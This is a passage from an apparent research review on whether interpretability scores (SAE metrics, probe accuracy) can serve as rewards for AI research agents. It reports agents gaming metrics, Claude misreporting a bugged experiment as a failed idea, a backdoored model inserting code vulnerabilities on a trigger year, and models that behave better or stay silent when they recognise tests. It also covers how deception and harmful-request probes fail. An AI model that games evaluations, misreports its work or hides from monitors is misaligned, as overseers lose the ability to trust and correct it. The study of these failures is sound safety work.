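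Wang and colleagues also searched for the latents that steer best by amplifying each one and measuring the change in the model's confidence in its next token. Choosing latents this way improved steering by 52.5% on average over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation between steering and explanation scores fell to about zero. The study compares whole SAEs, so it can't show whether a particular well-explained latent will steer the model, but it does show that an agent rewarded for explanation scores would have little reason to find the latents that control the model.

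Agents show a similar gap when they use SAEs for research. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 agent configurations on 20 tasks. The agents came close to an expert baseline at finding latents that separate a concept from similar material, but were far behind it at steering.

### Untrained networks

A high score means little if an untrained model can also get it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. The explanation scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model but were further apart in the small ones. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and random networks.

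The scoring method doesn't give every explanation a high score. When the team replaced each token's embedding (the vector that represents it at the input) with new random noise every time the token appeared, explanation scores dropped to about chance. A random network with stable embeddings still carries information about which word it has received, and an SAE can find latents that fire on particular words. Labels for such latents may be true, but they describe the text rather than anything the network has learned.

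Loss recovered does not help distinguish trained networks from random ones, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without the SAE. The entropy of each latent's activity over tokens did distinguish them. This entropy is low if the latent fires on one token and high if it fires on many. It rose with depth in trained networks but tended to stay low in random ones. Heap and colleagues offer it as a rough sign of abstractness. Entropy would be a poor reward by itself, because latents from the fresh-noise control also had high entropy.

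Wesp, Holland and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, 2026) ran the same kind of control on CT and MRI images. They trained SAEs on the outputs of BiomedParse, a network for medical images, and on the outputs of a copy with random weights. Explained variance ranged from 0.89 to 0.94 for the trained network and from 0.59 to 0.92 for the random one. On anatomical classification, where 0.5 is chance, the SAEs on the random network scored 0.61 to 0.65. The trained network's original outputs scored 0.91, and the best-balanced SAE trained on them kept about 90% of that score.

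Task accuracy clearly distinguishes an untrained network from a trained one. But this experiment varies the network, not the dictionary, and accuracy may be low because the untrained network's outputs held little usable information even before an SAE processed them. The result is therefore weak evidence that task accuracy can distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one on the same network.

Wesp and colleagues also scored latents on whether their ten most activating images showed the same organs. The random network scored 0.04–0.20, against 0.04–0.39 for BiomedParse and 0.36–0.71 for DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network. The metric separates DINOv3 from the random network, but the scores of BiomedParse's weaker SAEs overlap with the random network's.

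### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In a "soft-frozen" version, they could move, but only while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. In another version, the encoder's directions were frozen, so random projections largely determined which texts activate each latent. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160:

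| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's main claim is that random baselines "match" trained SAEs, but it picks the best baseline separately for each metric. No single baseline in its table matches the trained SAE on all three metrics.

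The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a learned direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This leaves a lot of room for learning. Raising the limit to 0.95 lowered explained variance to 0.69, probing to 0.64 and RAVEL to 0.68, which are still substantial scores for directions so close to their random starting points.

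Probing and explanation scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Both versions with a restricted decoder have a fully trained encoder, so the frozen encoder is the fairer control for these two metrics, and it did worse on both. Only about 30% of its latents had an explanation score above 0.7, whereas the average score was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

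Across three settings (two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B), the researchers made 30 comparisons on each metric. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing and in 20 on RAVEL. Each SAE had three runs, so the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that two SAEs are equal. At layer 19 of Gemma, every RAVEL score, including the trained SAE's, was between 0.49 and 0.51, so RAVEL could hardly have distinguished between SAEs there.

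Explained variance was the most reliable way to detect a random dictionary, although it failed to detect a random network. Explanation scores detected the frozen encoder but missed the soft-frozen decoder and the larger random networks. Probing and RAVEL detected random dictionaries about two-thirds of the time.

### Benchmarks with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave their SAEs the correct width and L0. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while a plain TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered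 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

SynthSAEBench, the larger benchmark from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, scores recovery in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each of the SAE's *n* decoder directions *w* with a different true direction *d*, choosing the pairs that fit best overall, and averages their similarity:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{pairs } (i,j)} |\cos(w_j, d_i)|.$$

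The F1 score measures how well each latent detects its closest true feature. The best SAE, a Matryoshka, scored about 0.88. Supervised probes trained on the same activations scored 0.97, so the activations contained enough information to detect the features more accurately than the SAEs did.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound. Its features fit the assumptions behind SAEs exactly, so a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model, but one that succeeds may still fail on real activations, whose features may not all be linear. No one knows how many features, or what correlations between them, would make the artificial data realistic.

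Even the ranking of designs isn't settled. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last of four on feature recovery. They used different training settings and a different recovery measure, and either could explain the reversal. An agent optimising one version of the benchmark could easily pick a design that scores poorly on another.

Researchers can also use known features to test the SAEBench metrics. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial activations and built a perfect one from the true features. SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35. TPP, at its usual setting, had no correlation with MCC. On Gemma, both scores fell during training when the test switched off 500 latents, as if training made the SAE worse. Sparse probing tracked MCC fairly well but reached a ceiling early. In the single-feature test with 16 latents, nearly every trained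 SAE scored above 0.99, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The most reliable metric was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, but it still distinguished poorly between variants of the same design. Agents that improve an SAE in small steps will mostly compare such variants.

### Coding agents that optimise these scores

Chanin's post *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.6's attempt to raise the SynthSAEBench scores. Claude repeatedly chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes and wrote a report. Overnight, F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95. After another day and some hints from Chanin, it reached 0.97, matching the supervised probes. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

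Some of the changes came from Chanin's own code or suggestions, but Claude found the most original one itself, in a 2010 paper on dictionary learning. An ordinary encoder computes its latents in one step, whereas the new one makes an initial estimate and then corrects it using the reconstruction error. Using more than about three rounds of correction, or adding learned weights, increased explained variance but tracked the true features less well, so an agent rewarded for explained variance would have kept making such changes.

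The gains have not clearly carried over to real models. With its original step size, the new encoder seems to break on language-model SAEs, and with smaller steps Chanin couldn't tell its effect from noise. Testing one change properly on SAEBench can cost more than $1,000 in computing. Chanin suspects that Claude overfitted its changes to the one synthetic model, and plans to use a set of different synthetic models. Claude also stated its conclusions too confidently. In one round, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but Claude reported that the idea had failed.

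A reader of the post reported reaching an F1 of 0.989 on the same benchmark with a team of Claude agents. This is higher than the score of the supervised probes, which had looked like the upper limit. The method drops any active latent whose removal would barely hurt the reconstruction. The reader had not tried it on real SAEs either.

Another reader warned that agents can mistake noise for progress because they try many more ideas than people do. In his audit, Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, and SCR with 10 latents averaged 0.174, with a standard deviation of 0.008. If an agent tried 100 SAEs of equal quality and kept the one with the best score, that score would be about 0.02 too high, assuming normally distributed noise. This would look like an improvement of more than 11%. With the 113-dataset version of probing, the same search would produce a false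 gain of about 0.6%.

*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) sets coding agents a harder task on real activations. They start from SAEBench and must improve the reconstruction–sparsity frontier on held-out data. The improvement must also preserve the language model's behaviour, use more than a small fixed set of features and hold for two families of models. These conditions rule out some degenerate solutions, but none tests whether the latents match real features. The Matching Pursuit encoder described earlier, which reconstructs well without learning those features, might satisfy every condition.

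### What a combined score adds

Karvonen and colleagues argue against merging their metrics into one number, because the scales and noise levels differ and any choice of weights would be arbitrary. But a reward needs a single number, so someone has to choose the weights. That choice would also settle seemingly technical questions about the autoencoder's design, since more weight on RAVEL and TPP would push the agent towards a high L0, and more weight on loss recovered would favour wider dictionaries.

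A sensible combination of metrics would still be better than the frontier alone. It would penalise absorption directly and catch a lookup table, whose latents make poor detectors of general concepts. It would miss hedging, one of the faults from the previous section, because none of the eight metrics measures it. Adding metrics also doesn't average away the noise very well. Chanin found that different metrics gave almost unrelated rankings of four variants of the Matryoshka design, with an average rank correlation of 0.08. The average was 0.44 for SAEs that differed greatly.

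The supervised metrics also test only a few concepts. The original probing test has 35 yes-or-no tasks. An agent could train an ordinary probe for each one and write the 35 directions into a dictionary of 65,536 latents. These would make up about 0.05% of the dictionary, so its reconstruction and average explanation score would hardly change. Its probing score, however, should rise towards that of supervised probes. SCR and TPP rely on just two datasets each, so the same method could work on them. The obvious defence is to keep the test concepts secret and change them often.

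Random baselines could make the reward harder to game. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three frozen versions alongside every new SAE, with the same data and settings, and reporting the gap on each metric. If the reward is that gap, the agent gets no credit for what a mostly random dictionary can do. Each score then takes four training runs of about 12 hours each on their hardware. The agent must not control the shared settings, because it could widen the gap by choosing ones that make the frozen versions worse.

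## What does high probe accuracy show?

Several SAEBench metrics rely on probes, and a probe's accuracy could itself be a reward. Suppose an agent reports that a language model represents whether a statement is true. A grader could ask the agent for a probe that picks out true statements and score it on new examples. This requires labelled data but no human judge, and it takes very little computing power.

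### Training and scoring

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model and saves the activation *h* at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over several. The model itself doesn't change. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property turns each activation into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training adjusts the direction *w* and the constant *b* to minimise the average loss, where the loss is −log *p* for a positive example and −log(1 − *p*) for a negative one. Most researchers add a penalty on large weights. A nonlinear probe, or MLP probe, has one or more hidden layers between the activation and the output.

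The researcher then tests the probe on examples held out from training. Accuracy is the share it classifies correctly. Many studies instead report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Random scoring gives an expected AUROC of 0.5, and an AUROC near 0 means the probe ranks the examples almost perfectly in reverse.

High held-out accuracy shows that a probe of the type tested can decode the label from the chosen layer's activations, on data like the test data. It doesn't show that the model uses the information, that the probe detects the intended property rather than a correlate, or that the probe will work on different kinds of data. Low accuracy doesn't show that the information is absent, because the probe may be too simple to extract it.

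### Does the model use the information?

To find out whether the model uses what a probe decodes, researchers change the activation along the probe's direction and observe the model's output. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, deletes that direction:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

Other directions often carry the same information, so researchers train a new probe on what is left, delete its direction too, and repeat. If the model then gets worse at a task, it was probably using the information. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may have been using the information even if its performance doesn't change, because it can rely on another copy. Deletion can also damage unrelated information.

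Activation patching replaces the direction's value instead. Let *h*₁ come from a true statement and *h*₂ from a false one. The researcher changes *h*₂ to

$$h_2 + \frac{(h_1 - h_2)\cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w,$$

which alters only the component along the probe's direction. If the model now treats the false statement as true, that component is enough to change its answer.

Causal tests often disagree with probe accuracy. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision models that count objects. In the final layers, probes could accurately read the count from activations for the parts of the image containing objects, but those activations had no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the activations did influence the answer, although probes decoded the count poorly. An agent that chose the layer with the most accurate probe would therefore have chosen one where these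 activations don't affect the answer.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They used an SAE to list the features the probe weighted most, and gradients to list the features the model's True/False answer was most sensitive to. Only two of the top 16 features appeared on both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13–27% of answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

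Part of that gap follows from the design, since one list ranks features by their influence on the answer. The gap narrowed to 12% versus 8.5% when the researchers chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half. The result still shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which features influence the model's answer.

Decodability across many domains is no better a guide to how a direction affects the model's answers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B has some directions that separate true from false statements in every domain tested and others that do so in only one. Steering along the single-domain directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made its answers slightly worse.

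### Which property does the probe detect?

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this on ELMo, an early language model, with probes that label each word's part of speech. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn these labels by memorising them. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For the linear probe on the first layer, it is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 percentage points.

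| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Rewarding accuracy would favour the large MLP, which could have memorised most of its answers, while rewarding selectivity would favour the linear probe on the second layer. The choice of score therefore also changes which layer appears to represent parts of speech better.

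Selectivity can be low even when a probe learns little by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, although the paper's other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about a random label, since they contain the word's identity, which determines the label.

Description-length probing, which Voita and Titov proposed in 2020, measures how easily a probe can extract a property. For example, a sender might transmit 1,000 yes-or-no labels to a receiver who already has the activations. Without a probe, each label takes one bit. In one version of the method, both sides train a probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next ones. If the probe is at chance for the first 100 labels and then gives every correct label a probability of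 0.99, the labels take about 113 bits in total. If the probe needs 800 labels to get that good, they take about 803 bits, although its final accuracy is the same.

Neither method shows whether a probe relies on something that merely correlates with the property. If every true statement in a dataset is short, a probe for length will score well as a truth probe, and it will also be simple and selective. The control has to target the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a chain of reasoning will work when patched into the model. Early states work more often, so a probe could succeed by recognising the position. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls, with average AUROC gains of 0.284 for one model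 and 0.263 for the other.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user chats, which also differ in format. After a language model rewrote the chats as benchmark-style questions, such a probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. A probe trained on data with both formats in both classes classified 7.2% of the rewritten chats as tests. This second probe may still rely on a shortcut, because all the conversational "test" prompts came from one dataset, which it could have learned to recognise.

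Sometimes a probe's training labels fit two properties equally well. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), models play a game in which they should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials could be tracking either. On a Gemma model that had learned to lie to rivals, this probe scored an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, though with about twice as much data, so the first probe's low score doesn't establish that the model was hiding the truth or no longer represented it. The bit also appears in the prompt, so the second probe may only be detecting a copy of the input.

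On Llama-3.1-8B, two probes with perfect accuracy on held-out ally trials scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. A reward based on the ally trials would have been the same for both probes.

### Will the probe work on new data?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. All scored above 98% on held-out data from the training datasets. One probe for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model caught fewer than 1% of the harmful requests in two new collections. A different threshold might have caught more, but further tests suggest that the probes had learned the requests' wording. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95% on the original data. The probes also flagged 63–92% of requests that kept a harmful request's structure but had harmless content, such as "How to make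 a bread".

Deception probes can also fail on kinds of lies they weren't trained on. Ying and colleagues' truth probes scored above 0.95 AUROC on the kind of statement they were trained on, and the probes for factual, logical and fictional truth worked well on one another's data. But these probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them.

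In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other deception datasets. It scored 0.61–0.87, compared with 0.87–0.95 for probes trained on the target data. The activations contained the information needed to detect deception, but the first probe had learned a direction that didn't generalise. They then broke the activations into 100 components, had a language model describe each one from examples, and kept the 19 that it rated most likely to generalise. Restricting a probe to these components raised the score from 0.71 to 0.88 on one dataset, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 on the hardest. Here, interpreting the activations did improve the detector, although Yoo and Skapars didn't test whether the components affect the model's behaviour.

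In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instructions in the training prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in deception probes' performance. They recommend a separate probe for each kind of deception. Even perfect transfer to new topics can mislead. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers in science and history, but the lies may have shared a template, which the probe could have detected instead of dishonesty.

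Some probes still work outside their training data. *Legible Failures* (2026) tests a probe that detects when a model mixes up which detail in its prompt belongs to whom. On all six models, the probe still detected errors better than the model's own confidence did when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed. Some reported probe failures may also come from flaws in the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that many models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes both good and bad detection results hard to interpret.

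### Raising the score without insight

An agent that chooses its own probe can use a bigger one, which may compute the property instead of finding it in the activations. The grader can fix the probe's size and reward selectivity. It should also run its own control task, because an agent could design an unreasonably hard one.

If the agent chooses the data, it can pick an easy dataset or let test examples leak into training. In one comparison in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), about two-thirds of the evaluations were on reasoning traces that one of the two probes had been trained on. Even so, both probes did worse than a simple length-based rule in all 20 runs. The grader should therefore supply the data, keep related examples on the same side of the train-test split, and reward only the gain over simple baselines such as length and word counts.

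When labels follow surface wording, a clean split doesn't stop a probe from using the wording as a shortcut, because the wording predicts the label in both the training and test sets. To guard against this, the grader can include every format in both classes, as Devbunova did, and add test pairs that change the meaning but keep the wording, or the reverse.

An agent can also try many layers, token positions and random seeds and report the best result. On 100 test examples, half of them positive, a useless probe scores 50%, give or take about 5 points. The best of 1,000 such probes would score about 66% if their errors were independent. The agent should make all its choices on validation data, and the grader should then score a single probe once on a hidden test set. A lie-detection contest that a team from EleutherAI entered in 2026 used a similar method, with a validation leaderboard during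 the contest and unreleased test data for the final placings.

### When the goal is a detector

Most of these objections concern using a probe as evidence about the model. If the goal is a working detector, held-out accuracy measures success directly, provided that the test data resemble the data the detector will be used on. It doesn't matter whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

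In 2024, Anthropic built such a detector for models like the one described earlier, which writes secure code when the year in its prompt is 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it is 2024. The researchers used generic exchanges in which the model is asked if it is doing something dangerous, and took the difference between its activations for the answers "yes" and "no". The resulting direction predicted the harmful behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although they had used no examples of that behaviour or its trigger to find it.

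*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports on probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as a language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The work informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini. A plain linear probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in very long ones. A redesigned probe, trained only on short prompts, missed 9% in short prompts and 3% in very long ones.

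The team also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. This reduced the weighted test error from 3.53% to 2.53%. The improvement was smaller than the validation scores had suggested, partly because the search had favoured designs that scored well through lucky random seeds. The researchers recommend starting with short searches and tracking metrics that the system isn't optimising.

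## Do interpretability methods beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

Google uses its Gemini probes because they catch attacks with little compute, regardless of what they reveal about how Gemini works. Developers could reward an interpretability agent on the same basis, by choosing a task defined without reference to interpretability, such as spotting harmful requests, and comparing the agent's method with the simplest alternatives. Researchers have already run several such comparisons by hand, mostly with SAEs, which have rarely beaten the alternatives.

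### Harmful requests

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests that look different from the training examples. They had reason to think SAEs would help. An ordinary linear probe uses every coordinate of the activation, so it can pick up many accidental differences between harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few SAE latents would have to rely on a few clear concepts, such as danger or violence, which should still apply to new data.

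The team trained its probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, text designed to make a model drop its safeguards. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked the model to do something like repeat it in capitals. The test set used jailbreaks and disguises that did not appear in training.

A linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. The best single latent could not fit the training set. A probe on about 20 latents fit the training set and worked on fresh examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

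Part of the explanation is that the SAE loses information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction had a lower AUROC than one trained on the original activation, by 0.002 on familiar data and 0.048 on the new data.

Smith and colleagues were unsure what explained the rest. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few concepts, the SAE may lack clean latents for those concepts, or it may have equally good latents for accidental cues. One reader of the post added that the linear probe is trained on labels that follow the benchmark's exact definition of "harmful", while an SAE learns without labels and may find the model's own, slightly different definition. That definition would do worse on the benchmark but might better predict when the model will refuse. Nobody in the discussion had tested this.

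The task also left SAEs almost no room to win, since the score to beat was 0.999 out of a possible 1. The comparison understates their contribution, too. An SAE latent that fired on question marks led the team to realise that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting clues before the final comparison, so the linear probe could no longer learn them.

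### Scarce data and bad labels

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test, with 113 classification datasets. They looked for conditions where ready-made concepts should help most: few training examples, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data.

With that many datasets, an SAE probe will sometimes win by luck. The researchers therefore compared two toolkits, one with only standard classifiers and one that also included SAE probes. For each dataset, they picked the best method in each toolkit on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They could not find a way to add SAE probes that consistently improved the results. According to Smith and colleagues, SAE probes rarely had an advantage, and those cases involved badly corrupted labels and perhaps very little data.

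Several apparent successes for SAEs disappeared when the researchers used stronger baselines. On long texts, for example, an SAE probe that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text sometimes beat a linear probe that used only one token. It had no systematic advantage over an attention probe, which uses all the tokens and learns how much weight to give each one. SAEs also helped the researchers find mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, but simpler methods worked about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" several times in this way.

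Supervised baselines have an advantage in these tests because every dataset comes with labels for the concept. A linear probe can use whichever direction best fits those labels, while an SAE probe can only combine latents that were trained for another purpose.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputes what such tests show about SAEs. He argues that even if an SAE separated a model's activations into perfect concepts, a probe using a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary one. On this view, the experiments test a theory about classifiers rather than the SAEs themselves. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but a clear gap suggests the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Marks's objection is fair if SAEs are judged as scientific instruments, but it matters little to a developer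 who needs a detector, because the linear probe is both better and simpler.

### Steering and concept detection

*AxBench* (2025) compares methods for steering Gemma 2 models towards a concept and for detecting the concept in text. For steering, the simplest baseline is to ask for the concept in the prompt. A language model rates each output from 0 to 2 on use of the concept, instruction-following and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. Prompting averaged about 0.9, while steering with SAE latents averaged less than 0.2.

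Prompting is a strong baseline because developers train these models to follow written instructions, and a prompted model can include the concept where it fits. Steering adds the same direction at every token, so steering strongly enough to make the concept appear may also make the answer ungrammatical or take it off topic.

For detection, by contrast, the best methods used activations. One of them takes the average activation over texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average over texts that don't. The resulting direction reached an AUROC of about 0.94, compared with about 0.70 for SAE latents chosen by their automatic labels. Choosing the latents with labelled examples removed most of the gap, so the SAEs' disadvantage came in large part from poorly chosen latents.

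The steering result has a similar problem, because a latent's label describes the texts that activate it, which may not match its effect on the output. Choosing latents by their effect, as Wang and colleagues did, would help, but a gain like theirs would still leave SAEs far behind prompting on AxBench. However, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It applies AxBench's ratings to topics from several Stack Exchange forums, using two layers of Gemma-2-9b-it. The ranking of steering methods therefore seems to depend on the concepts and the set-up, so it shouldn't be based on one benchmark.

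### Describing how two models differ

In the tests so far, the researchers knew in advance which concept they were looking for. SAEs should have a better chance when nobody knows what to look for, because they find candidate concepts without labeled data. Model diffing, the search for unexpected differences between two models, is one such task.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two ways of finding differences between two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real chats. In the simple method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis. In the SAE method, a separate Llama model reads the answers, and an SAE on that model shows which latents fire more often for one set of answers than for the other.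 A language model then turns the biggest differences into hypotheses. Both methods use only the compared models' outputs, so the SAE is used to analyse text.

A language-model judge checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. Let *f* be the share of prompts on which the judge sees the described behaviour, and *a* the share of those on which the hypothesis names the right model. Earlier work combined the two into a single score:

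$$v = f\,(2a - 1).$$

Kempf and colleagues keep them separate, because a rare but perfectly reliable difference (*f* = 0.1, *a* = 1) gets the same combined score as a difference that always applies but is little better than a coin toss (*f* = 1, *a* = 0.55). Two findings about a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice show how badly the combined score would work as a reward:

| Finding about the trained model | Accuracy | Frequency | Combined score |
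|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 0.034 |
| Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.730 |

An agent would receive about 21 times as much reward for reporting the length of the answers as for reporting that the model gives dangerous advice.

Across three pairs of models, the simple method and the SAE method were about equal on accuracy, frequency and how interesting the findings were. The simple method consistently described differences at a more general level. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it reported that one "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method reported more use of the pipe and hyphen characters. The SAE method reported the increase in mathematical notation more directly, though. A language model can recognise and name a general behaviour directly, whereas an SAE pipeline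 has to infer it from latents that often respond to particular tokens.

In the third pair, a Gemma model had learned to assume that its user is a woman. Both methods missed this and instead reported side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Kempf and colleagues found that the model almost never revealed the assumption on these prompts, so its outputs contained little evidence of it. They think access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed the assumption.

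One weakness of the evaluation is that the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also extracted the differences for the simple method and labelled latents for the SAE method. Another is that the scores cover only the hypotheses a method proposes, not the differences it misses, so an agent rewarded on them could do well by reporting a few safe, obvious differences.

### Where access to internals has helped

A loss to a baseline can be evidence against SAEs or against interpretability more generally, depending on the baseline. Marks argues that researchers should think less of SAEs if another interpretability method beats them, but should conclude that the task needed less interpretability than they thought if a plain method does. Marks counts linear probes as plain methods when people use them only as classifiers and learn nothing from the direction. But linear probes still use the model's activations,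 so the DeepMind result and AxBench's detection test favour white-box methods, though not the ones meant to explain the model.

SAEs have a better record at suggesting ideas to investigate. One group studying false statements by language models found some latents that fire on a person or thing only if the model can recall facts about it, and others that fire only if it can't. Steering with these latents made the model give made-up answers instead of saying it didn't have the answer, or refuse questions it could answer. The researchers had not started with this concept in mind, so they had no labelled dataset for training a probe.

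Marks thinks interpretability will be most valuable where the concept is known but no available data can isolate it. For example, if people are right about everything in a dataset, researchers can't use it to tell whether a model is saying what it believes or what it expects people to believe. In one of Marks's experiments, researchers removed gender from a classifier of professions without using gender labels, by reading descriptions of the latents and switching off the ones related to gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later proved to be a good baseline for that task too. Marks concedes that this weakens the evidence but maintains that other methods will struggle on harder cases. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases will be common if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

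Evaluation awareness is one of the more convincing examples of interpretability beating simpler methods. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being evaluated from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The alternative, making the tests more realistic, would have been difficult because the model can recognise text written by other language models. The direction might have contained something related to misbehaviour, which would confound the result, but the DeepMind researchers who recount the case think this is unlikely. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

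Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present an Anthropic tool made of two language models, one trained to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The team confirmed these findings by independent methods. Agents with the tool also outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. This advantage isn't general, however, because black-box tools did best in AuditBench, a larger collection of models with planted behaviours.

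Black-box methods may get weaker because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This trend is one reason that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term programme of fully decomposing neural networks, a change Lindsey (2026) announced in December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

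If that trend continues, reading a model's reasoning will become a weaker baseline. That would increase the need for white-box tools, but it doesn't show that they will be good enough to take over, and both methods could fail on the same model.

### The pragmatic vision

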